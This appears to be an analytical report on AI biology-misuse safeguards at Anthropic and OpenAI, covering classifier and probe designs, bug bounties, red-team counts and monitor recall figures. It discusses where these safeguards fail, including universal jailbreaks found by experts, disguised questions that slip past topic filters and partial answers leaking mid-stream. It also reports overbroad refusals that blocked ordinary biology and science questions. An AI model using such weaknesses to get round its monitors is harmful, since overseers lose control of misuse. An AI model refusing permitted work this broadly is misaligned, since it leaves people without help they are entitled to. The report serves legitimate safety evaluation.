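Further red-teaming showed that the original output classifier, which read Claude's answer without the question, could miss answers that looked innocent alone but were dangerous in context. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

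Anthropic then reduced compute use by adding a classifier that needs less compute in front of the existing one. The first classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second. Because the first classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, Anthropic can make it oversensitive without annoying users. In the first version of this two-stage design, about 10% of traffic went to the second classifier.

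In the final version, a linear probe replaced the low-compute classifier. The probe reuses activations, the internal numbers Claude produces as it processes text. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. These calculations take almost no compute compared with running a second language model.

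If the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

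Anthropic tested each design with human red teamers, who tried to get answers to eight prohibited questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. The last column gives the extra computing the safeguards need as a share of what the previous generation needed.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
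|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two-stage with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing for Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The extra computing is therefore no longer much of a reason to leave a model unprotected.

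The improvement in robustness is less certain because red teamers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 queries, compared with the between three and four expected at the previous generation's rate. If the final design were no better than the old one, a result that good would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The larger test of the two-stage system without the probe is more convincing, since red teamers found five vulnerabilities when ten or eleven would be expected at the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments between some tests, so the results aren't perfectly comparable.

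No red teamer in the bounty found a single attack that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions. The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* highlights this result and presents the two-stage system without the probe as ready for production. But in a footnote to the fuller paper, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. They report no universal jailbreak for the final version, which had about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The jailbreaks of the earlier system suggest that a bounty can miss attacks a well-equipped expert would find.

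Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38-point increase in refusal rate from the 2025 paper as the baseline. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous generation, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one. One refusal in 2,000 queries is still very low for ordinary users, but it is an average over all traffic. A virologist would presumably get far more refusals than someone asking for help with a spreadsheet.

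### Running the safeguards between launches

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it changed the classifiers repeatedly after May 2025, both to make them more robust and to make them cheaper. The published redesign was one of these changes. Before deploying a significant change, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty on the new system. This is sensible, because a cheaper classifier could easily be weaker. However, a new Claude model behind unchanged classifiers would not trigger a bounty under this rule.

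Anthropic also put less emphasis on offline monitoring, the review of conversations after they happen. In May 2025 it had presented this as a way to find jailbreaks in actual use and measure how often they appeared. By February 2026 it had concluded that the results weren't "actionable enough to prioritize". Anthropic gives no figures on what the monitoring found, so outsiders can't judge whether that conclusion was right.

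Anthropic reported in February that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the May 2025 launch, which is better than its original forecast that one would be available on up to 10–20% of days. But an attacker who has found a jailbreak has no reason to publish it, and reviewing past conversations is one of the few ways to catch such a person. Because the decision reduces that review, Anthropic depends more on outsiders to find and report weaknesses. It also pays companies to search criminal forums for jailbreaks, but acknowledges that finding none could mean only that the searchers didn't get into the right places.

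The main source of outside reports is a standing bug bounty on HackerOne. Approved hackers sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a guarded model. They try to extract informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated grader decides whether they have succeeded. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for partial ones, to encourage hackers to report attacks that work on only a few questions. Anthropic can watch the attempts and use them to train better classifiers. An average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025.

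When the programme began, the maximum payment was $26,000. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. At $45,000, the same work pays $900 an hour, which is probably enough to attract capable people. A continuous programme is much better than a single test before launch because attackers keep learning.

Eight questions are a small sample, though. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions and only four on the hardest, so the choice of questions can make a system look strong or weak. The hackers have also agreed to Anthropic's rules, which a real attacker wouldn't do.

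The bounty and other outside testing uncovered jailbreaks. By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. In May 2025, it had expected to fix many problems within one to ten days and to need weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental flaw. It didn't publish the actual times, which matter because a slow fix would give an attacker some of the sustained access that the system is supposed to prevent.

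### What Anthropic re-tested for the later models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that ASL-3 protections apply to the new model, again as a precaution. Anthropic's policy at the time required a full new assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold or greater increase in effective computing power, as judged by tests in risky subjects, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests.

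Those tests included a shortened, English-only version of the plainly prohibited requests Anthropic had used for Opus 4. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76%, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4 on the same questions. By coincidence, Anthropic had reported the same 98.76% in May for Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on, but the two figures can't be compared because Anthropic had since changed the questions and reported no separate result for Opus 4.1 with the safeguards on. The Opus 4.1 results measure the model's tendency to refuse, not how the classifiers performed with it.

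In simulated conversations with an automated tester, Anthropic also found that Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse, such as requests for help with weapons, about 25% less often than Opus 4. This improvement in the model itself is welcome, but it doesn't replace testing the classifiers, which exist for cases where someone has already persuaded the model not to refuse.

Sonnet 4.5 went through a much more demanding test as the model Cunningham and colleagues used for their final design. They trained the probe on its activations, had red teamers attack the combined system for about 1,700 hours, and ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They ran this trial as a "shadow deployment", in which the new classifiers score real conversations without controlling what users see. The single high-risk vulnerability and the 0.05% refusal rate are therefore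 results for this pairing of model and classifier.

Anthropic included safeguard tests in its system card for Opus 4.5 and added new, harder ones for Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 risk report, it made a single argument for all its ASL-3 models, which by then also included Sonnet 4.6. It based this argument on the bug bounty, outside red-teaming and the absence of known public jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't break this evidence down by model, so readers can't tell from it whether Opus 4.6 was easier or harder to jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5.

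Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, reports that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This finding helps Anthropic decide which protections Opus 4.8 needs, but a capability test can't show whether those protections work with the model.

### Whether one test can cover many models

Anthropic has some evidence that the classifiers matter more than the model they guard. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from their first bounty against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this result when they compare an old system guarding Sonnet 3.7 with a new one guarding Opus 4.

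The experiment shows that refusal training made little difference to these attacks. A more capable model might still make a difference, because many jailbreaks make Claude worse at its work. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Opus 4, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A stronger model may be able to give a good answer despite the same disguise. Before its May 2025 test, Anthropic discarded any disguise that was too complex for the unguarded model to handle. That was reasonable for that model, but a later one might handle some of the discarded disguises.

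Anthropic counts an answer as harmful if it contains at least half the detail that the same model would give without safeguards. Half the detail from Opus 4.6 may be more dangerous than half the detail from Sonnet 3.7, so the risk can rise even if the measured jailbreak rate stays the same.

The redesign further weakens the case for a single test. The original classifiers read only text, but the new probe depends on one particular model's activations. A model with different internals therefore needs a newly trained probe, although Anthropic still doesn't have to retrain Claude itself to use the system. The probe contributes slightly more than half of the final score. It also determines which conversations reach the second classifier, so a poor probe could let an attack through without a second check.

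Faults can also appear in the software around a classifier. During the first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in this software. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, yet users could receive up to 128 more tokens afterward. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this error. Anthropic now regularly sends identical prompts through its own service and the Amazon and Google clouds to check that all three block the same content.

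Reusing old results was reasonable for Opus 4.1, a small update to a model Anthropic had just tested, but it is much harder to justify for a substantially stronger model or one with a new probe. In May 2025, Anthropic promised that its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, would review the evidence on jailbreaks and coverage before it deployed a novel model, but the promise did not require new red-teaming. A reasonable minimum would be to replay a stored set of attacks against each new pairing of model and probe, with the safeguards on, and publish the result. Cunningham and colleagues already have about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers, so this would take little effort. It would miss attacks that only the new model makes possible, and finding those still requires people to try to break that model.

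## Anthropic's wider biology blocking from Claude Fable 5 onward

On 9 June 2026, twelve days after the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic released a model that it thought needed safeguards beyond its existing classifiers. The model comes in two versions with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, and at launch its new classifiers sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic ranks both above its Opus models, in what it calls the Mythos class.

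### Why the older classifiers covered too little

The ASL-3 classifiers block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic built them mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and it considered its 2025 models too weak to help more skilled users much. WDBO, a Florida broadcaster, quotes the company as saying Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

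Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, gives two reasons why the company's earlier, narrower blocking might no longer be enough. Anthropic had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. A skilled team wants help with research rather than the answers a novice would ask for, and its questions can look just like those of a vaccine laboratory. The older classifiers would let many of these questions through because Anthropic had deliberately designed them not to block most legitimate research.

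Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of how hard it is to separate beneficial from harmful uses of biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a blood-pressure drug, started from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

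The main evidence that Mythos 5 could help experts came from an exercise with a harmless goal. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the six teams included a plant disease expert. Two of the other three teams beat all of them on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

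Six teams is a very small sample, and the graders guessed the time saving rather than measuring it against teams working without a model. But other testers also rated Mythos 5 highly. Anthropic reports in the system card for the two versions that expert red teamers called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and that several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

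Mythos 5 did less well when Anthropic asked five teams of three to use it to plan a catastrophe. Every plan had critical gaps. Testers found that the model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, gave overconfident first plans, and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

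The automated tests for known weapons had become much less informative. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first long virology task, below the 0.89 that the much weaker Sonnet 4.5 had achieved. It also scored lower than models more recent than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic attributes that drop to shorter answers, which skipped small steps that earn marks, and doesn't think the model is worse at the task. On virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, about the same as the 0.57 of Mythos Preview, its limited-release predecessor.

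### Wider blocking below the CB-2 threshold

Anthropic widened the blocking even though it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It called this judgment "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The judgment depends partly on how Anthropic words the threshold. In February 2026, a model met it if it could significantly help a moderately funded team with expert support. By June, under version 3.3 of the policy, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is the main barrier to making novel weapons, which is much harder than helping a team. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success", which sounds much like the February definition. That definition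 also required weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes, so it isn't certain that Mythos 5 would have met it, but the case that it fell short would have been considerably weaker.

Anthropic added the classifiers anyway, so the CB-2 judgment made little difference to what the public can ask Fable 5. It may matter more for security, since Anthropic's February recommendations call for stronger security at CB-2, but Mythos 5 kept the ASL-3 controls. The company admits that a determined and highly capable state could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unprotected biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

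That is a serious gap, because the wider blocking is meant to stop well-resourced groups, and a classifier can't block misuse of a stolen copy. Anthropic says it doesn't believe that such states are prioritising an attempt, or that the risk of such access is higher than for other models on the market. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model. According to the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report again rated this risk as low and stressed the uncertainty.

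Acting before the model reached the threshold was reasonable given how close Anthropic thought it was. The disadvantage is that no published rule now determines which models get the wider blocking. Anthropic decides case by case, whereas an outsider could predict whether a new Claude model would get ASL-3 protections by comparing it with Opus 4.

### What happens to a blocked request

Anthropic trains the new classifiers from written rules, as it did the earlier ones, and the launch rules covered almost all of biology. If a pharmacist had asked Fable 5 in the Claude app in June 2026 how a blood-pressure drug works, a classifier would very probably have flagged the question. In what Anthropic calls a fallback, the app would then have sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8 and shown Opus's answer with a notice naming the model that wrote it.

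When developers build their own products on Claude, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and returns a category explaining why. Developers can write code to send the request to another model or ask Anthropic to do so automatically. In some of Anthropic's other interfaces, this fallback is automatic and can't be switched off.

A false alarm does much less harm with fallback. The pharmacist gets a decent answer from a slightly weaker model, whereas the older classifiers would have blocked the answer entirely. Anthropic can therefore tolerate far more false alarms than it could with a system that refuses. The drawback is that fallback treats a pharmacist and someone planning an attack the same way, since both questions go to Opus.

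Opus also needs safeguards, because the fallback sends it the most dangerous questions put to Fable 5. Anthropic treats recent Opus models as having CB-1 capabilities, so without safeguards they might answer well enough to help someone make a known weapon. Opus 4.8 has refusal training and the ASL-3 classifiers, which should block questions about known weapons. Anthropic also kept the ASL-3 classifiers on Fable 5, alongside the new ones.

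Opus's narrower classifiers will still let some dual-use research questions through, and Opus will answer them. Anthropic accepts this because it considers Opus less capable in biology than Fable 5. The fallback's protection against a skilled team therefore depends on the difference in ability between the two models.

That difference shrank within seven weeks. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to send blocked questions to the latest Opus model. It released Opus 5 on 24 July, and by early August the blocked questions were going to that model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the new model did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some, but cites other evidence that Mythos 5 is still stronger in this field.

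The virology questions with images show how little the automated tests can settle. On the original version of the test, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. After Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' settings, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful. Expert judgment may well be a better guide than automated tests, but the public has much less evidence for the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 than it had for the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

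Always falling back to the newest Opus model gives users better answers each time Anthropic improves Opus, but it is a poor safety rule because the protection weakens whenever Opus catches up with the stronger model in biology. Anthropic could avoid this by choosing the fallback model based on its biology results, even if that meant keeping an older model in service.

### Launching with almost all biology blocked

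Anthropic knew the launch classifiers were too broad. It had not yet worked out how to separate harmless biology from dangerous biology precisely enough, but it wanted to release the model for programming, office work and other uses. It says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". That estimate seems about right, since the first major correction came 59 days after launch.

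A broad block also has a safety advantage, because someone who disguises a dangerous question as ordinary biology gains nothing if the system diverts ordinary biology too. A narrower classifier has to tell worrying virology questions from innocent ones, and it can make mistakes that a broad block would avoid.

The wider blocking mostly affected people with biology or health questions. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers every new classifier, including those for cybersecurity, and averages in users who never mention biology. Biologists must have triggered fallbacks in a far higher share of their sessions.

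Independent testing gives a better sense of how broad the blocking is. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, which put it in second place. Counting refusals as wrong answers lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science exam questions, not requests for help with weapons. The result doesn't separate biology refusals from those in other subjects, so it can't give a false-alarm rate for the biology classifier alone.

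The blocking also made Fable 5 hard for outsiders to evaluate. On a different test, for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The combined score of 22.0% therefore reflects both models.

Ordinary users also noticed the blocking. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) described the range of blocked questions as sometimes comically broad. In *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Constantin (2026) quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". She also reports that harmless requests had tripped the safeguards and stopped some sessions mid-task.

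At launch, Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, to help detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests. The records will help only if Anthropic reviews past conversations, which it had given a low priority in February.

I think the launch decision is easier to defend than people joking about it implied, since most users who were blocked from using Fable 5 for biology still got an answer from a good model. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to launch early, but launching with a broad block was the more cautious way to do it, and deciding how to narrow that block was harder.

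### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the launch classifier with a more selective one. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school or university biology, and it gives health professionals more help with clinical work.

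Anthropic describes the change in terms of four kinds of content. The classifier is meant to block clearly harmful requests and dual-use research. It also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless but close to the dual-use ones. Everything else is clearly harmless. At launch, the margin took in most of biology, and the update made it much smaller. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. (Vetted scientists can get looser safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program.)

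In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of fallbacks before or after. The effect on a product's total fallbacks depends on the share caused by biology. An 85% cut would reduce the total by about 43% if biology caused half of them, but by only 8.5% if it caused a tenth. A programmer whose work mostly triggers the cybersecurity classifier might notice no difference.

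The figure doesn't measure whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one. If the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one diverted 150, the reduction would be 85% whether the new one caught all 20 or only ten. False alarms can fall because a classifier is more accurate, or because it is more lenient and also lets more attacks through.

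Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it doesn't give the rate of harmful requests missed by either version. It published a comparable figure for the Opus 4 classifiers, from a test with disguised harmful questions. A similar test on both versions of the Fable 5 classifier would show whether the update reduced safety and by how much, and Anthropic could publish the result without revealing the questions.

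The 85% reduction suggests how imprecise the launch classifier was. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at most about 15% of the launch classifier's biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests were necessary. The true share is probably lower, because the new classifier retains a safety margin.

Opus 5 is more than six weeks newer than Fable 5, although Constantin's report of the update calls it "an older and less capable model". Anthropic does describe Opus 5 as less capable.

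### Which later models got the wider blocking

Anthropic did not extend the new classifiers to every model it released after Fable 5. The table lists the biology blocking on each main release and the kinds of capability tests Anthropic reported with it.

| Models | System card | Biology blocking | Biology capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Wide for Fable 5 | Expert red teaming, uplift trials, crop-disease exercise, automated tests |
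| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Narrow (ASL-3) | Automated tests |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Wide for Fable 5.1 | Red teaming, crop-disease exercise, automated tests |

Opus 5 kept the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Anthropic justifies this in its summary by saying that the model's chemical and biological risk does not exceed that of Mythos 5. This argument is odd because Mythos 5's abilities were the reason for the wider blocking. The decision makes sense only if Opus 5 is clearly weaker than Mythos 5. Anthropic concludes that it is, though its automated tests show the two models performing about equally. Anthropic's approach also lets it skip slower work, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier.

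Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, probably kept the narrower safeguards too. Anthropic reports that the model does not advance the capability frontier compared with the Opus and Mythos models, and later described the expanded safeguards as going beyond those on "weaker models, including Opus 5".

Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, presumably in their August form. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic again treats the underlying model as CB-1 but not CB-2, and again applies the wider blocking as a precaution. Anthropic repeated much of the capability testing, and the results were slightly less worrying in some respects.

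In the new crop-disease exercise, two teams included specialists and three did not. This time the specialist teams did slightly better, but with only five teams, the change from June could easily be chance. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams' submissions from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. Both exercises suggest that the model makes up for much of a generalist's missing knowledge.

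Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 out of 4 for the help it provided, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had tested both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5. One chemistry expert gave it 0, while two others considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic's science fellows, who took part in this testing for the first time, produced plans that were marginally feasible.

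The red teamers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training, and Anthropic suspects that this version had more pronounced weaknesses than the released one. Anthropic relies on those weaknesses, such as poor judgment and a lack of new ideas, to conclude that the model falls short of CB-2, so it says this modestly reduces its confidence.

All of these tests measure what the model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic's cards for both Fable models have separate sections on attempts to break the cybersecurity classifiers, but no matching section for the biology ones. Its launch announcement for Fable 5 reports more than 1,000 hours of cybersecurity bug-bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. This result is not evidence about the biology classifiers, which follow different rules and which Anthropic has since loosened.

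Outside reviewers have focused on the capability judgment. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger tests with people, and commission independent risk assessments. According to the review, the newest automated CB-2 test appears to date from the Opus 4.8 card in May, before Anthropic released any of the models with the wider blocking.

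## OpenAI's monitors and account checks from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6

OpenAI's biology safeguards still follow the design it introduced with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The model refuses dangerous requests, a monitor checks what the model writes, and staff ban people who keep trying. OpenAI has added to it since then, but has not retested every part for every model.

### How a request passes through the layers

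All the layers use the same classification of biology content. OpenAI based it on a study, carried out with outside biosecurity experts, of how someone might build a weapon. It has three main categories:

- **Weaponization** is help that OpenAI thinks has almost no legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual use** is practical help with designing, changing or growing a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine or a medicine.
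- **Low-risk dual use** is general explanation that would not enable anyone to do laboratory work.

Ordinary users can get only low-risk help, which is why OpenAI planned trusted access for vetted scientists.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on hard prompts from biosafety specialists and on a set of prompts that resembled the riskier part of real traffic. The model answered 96.9% of the second set safely.

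OpenAI set the topic filter to catch at least 95% of biology content and measured 96.0%. About a quarter of what the filter passed on wasn't biology, which wastes some computing but doesn't block anyone.

The reasoning monitor then assigns the content to a category. In a test that OpenAI made deliberately hard, it caught 83.8% of what it should have blocked. The test included borderline cases between high and low risk and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. Biology experts labelled every example by hand.

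OpenAI acknowledged that the running summary ChatGPT agent shows users of its work could briefly include prohibited information, even if the monitor went on to block the final answer. OpenAI believed this information would rarely be detailed enough to help anyone, but it gave no figures.

In the last step, account enforcement, OpenAI bans users and looks for banned people who return under other accounts. A separate team handles new jailbreaks, which it learns about from social media, a bug bounty and live traffic. The team reproduces each attack, checks whether the monitor missed it, patches the system, and decides whether the model needs retraining.

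### What the two monitor stages catch together

The reasoning monitor sees only what the topic filter passes to it, so dangerous content has to trigger both. If the two stages make their mistakes independently, their combined recall (the share of dangerous content they catch) is:

0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804

The monitor as a whole would then miss about one dangerous item in five.

The assumption of independence makes little difference because the filter misses so little. The combined figure would be 79.8% in the worst case, where the reasoning monitor would have caught everything the filter missed, and 83.8% in the best case, where it would have caught none of it.

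OpenAI measured the two rates on different content, which matters much more. It tested the filter on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-generated labels, and the reasoning monitor on unusually hard examples. The monitor would probably catch more than 80% of plainly dangerous questions. But an attacker who disguises a question so that it doesn't look like biology might get past the filter far more often than 4% of the time. The system also checks each exchange at several points, so it may catch a dangerous answer after missing the question.

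The model's refusals reduce the risk further. ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the hard prompts. If the monitor missed 19.6% of those answers, an unsafe answer would reach the user on about 2.4% of the hard prompts. At that rate, someone who needed 24 such answers would have to make about 1,000 attempts, which would give the account reviewers many chances to notice.

The assumption that the model and the monitor fail independently is much riskier in this calculation. A trick that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, and if that always happened, the 2.4% would become 12.1%. An attacker who found a trick that reliably got past both could also reuse it for every question and would not need 1,000 attempts.

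OpenAI also tested the guarded system on people with no background in biosafety. Participants took one-hour quizzes on producing two known biological agents, once with only search engines and once with ChatGPT agent. The average score on one quiz was 44.7% with only search engines and 50.5% with ChatGPT agent. On the other, the averages were 37.8% and 36.9%, respectively.

OpenAI designed the test to detect a large effect and found none, but a smaller benefit is still possible. A one-hour quiz is also weak evidence about someone who returns to the model for weeks. Yet OpenAI relied on the test to argue that users were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge from many harmless-looking answers, and it repeated the argument for GPT-5.

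### Safe-completions in GPT-5

For GPT-5, released three weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced traditional refusal training with safe-completions. Traditional training teaches a model either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request seems acceptable. This works for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use biology, because the same question can come from a student or an attacker. Safe-completions reward the model for giving the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, so it has to judge whether its answer is safe rather than guess what the user intends. Someone who asks about growing a virus might get an explanation of the biology without a working protocol.

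The results below show how often each model answered safely without the monitor. OpenAI used the same two sets of prompts as for ChatGPT agent.

| Model | Hard prompts from biosafety specialists | Risky prompts resembling real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 93.6% | 96.8% |

GPT-5 gave about a third fewer unsafe answers than ChatGPT agent on the hard prompts, but did slightly worse on the prompts that resembled real traffic. Red teamers who compared GPT-5 with o3 judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time, plus or minus about seven points.

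OpenAI reports that safe-completions also made the remaining failures less severe. But unlike a refusal, a partial answer gives an attacker a little help, and a patient attacker could collect many partial answers.

For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the two-stage monitor from ChatGPT agent without changing its models or testing them further, and reprinted the old results in the GPT-5 card. Reusing the monitor is reasonable up to a point, because it reads only text. But safe-completions probably produce more answers near the line between low and high risk, where the monitor performs worst. OpenAI could have measured the monitor's recall on a few hundred of GPT-5's own answers with very little effort.

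### Extending the safeguards to the API

GPT-5 was also the first High-capability model in biology that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can ban the person who asked the question, but an API account belongs to a developer who may have thousands of customers, and OpenAI doesn't know who they are. Banning the developer to stop one attacker would cut off all of those customers.

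OpenAI responded by adding a field called safety_identifier, which lets developers give each of their users a distinct label. If OpenAI detects malicious requests under one label, it can hold back answers to that user until the monitor has checked them, or reject all of that user's later requests.

The field was optional at launch. OpenAI said it would recommend the field to developers whose traffic contained repeated requests for harmful biology, and might cut off those who declined to use it. An attacker who asked only occasional questions through a product that did not use the field would therefore be hard to single out.

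The developer could also be the attacker, so OpenAI looks for signs that developers are trying to get around the safeguards, and it may require identity or payment information before granting access. OpenAI has agreed with some business customers to keep no record of what the model writes for them. It still screens their traffic for dangerous biology as it passes through, but nobody can review that traffic later if a new jailbreak is discovered.

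The timing also differs. In some cases OpenAI runs the monitor while the model is still writing and interrupts the answer if the monitor detects a problem. The user may already have received part of the answer by then, although OpenAI can withhold the whole answer from users it has flagged.

### What the red teamers found

OpenAI published more detailed red-teaming counts for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 than most developers do. The table covers only biology.

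| Testers | System | Effort | Problems found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 biosafety specialists | ChatGPT agent | 179 submissions | 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold | OpenAI patched them or ruled the content allowed |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | 3 partial vulnerabilities | Each got past some layers but not all |
| UK AI Security Institute | o3 and early ChatGPT agent | 4 rounds | 7 universal attacks | OpenAI patched all 7 |
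| 19 biology specialists | GPT-5 through the API | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 of them practically useful for weapons work | The monitor would have blocked the 3 |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 through the API | 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities and 1 possible complete bypass | The bypass badly degraded the answers |
| Gray Swan's public arena | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports | The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 OpenAI reviewed |
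| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5 | Not given | Multiple attacks on the model, 1 of which beat every layer | OpenAI was patching the 1 at launch |

The Gray Swan result is the best evidence that the monitor adds protection beyond the model's own refusals. OpenAI sorted the 277 reports into six types of attack and reviewed ten of each. The monitor would have stopped 58 of the 60, and OpenAI concluded that its graders had mistakenly rated the other two as dangerous. If the 58 attacks had been independent, stopping all of them would suggest a true miss rate of no more than about 5%, but the ten examples of each type resembled one another. OpenAI also made the final judgment itself.

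The British institute found an attack on GPT-5 that got through every layer of safeguards, but it had help that a criminal would not have, including OpenAI's policy on biology content and the monitor's reasoning about what it blocked. OpenAI argued that a real user trying to develop such an attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned. That is plausible for a person working from one account, but the outcome then depends on how quickly reviewers act, and OpenAI didn't publish any review times.

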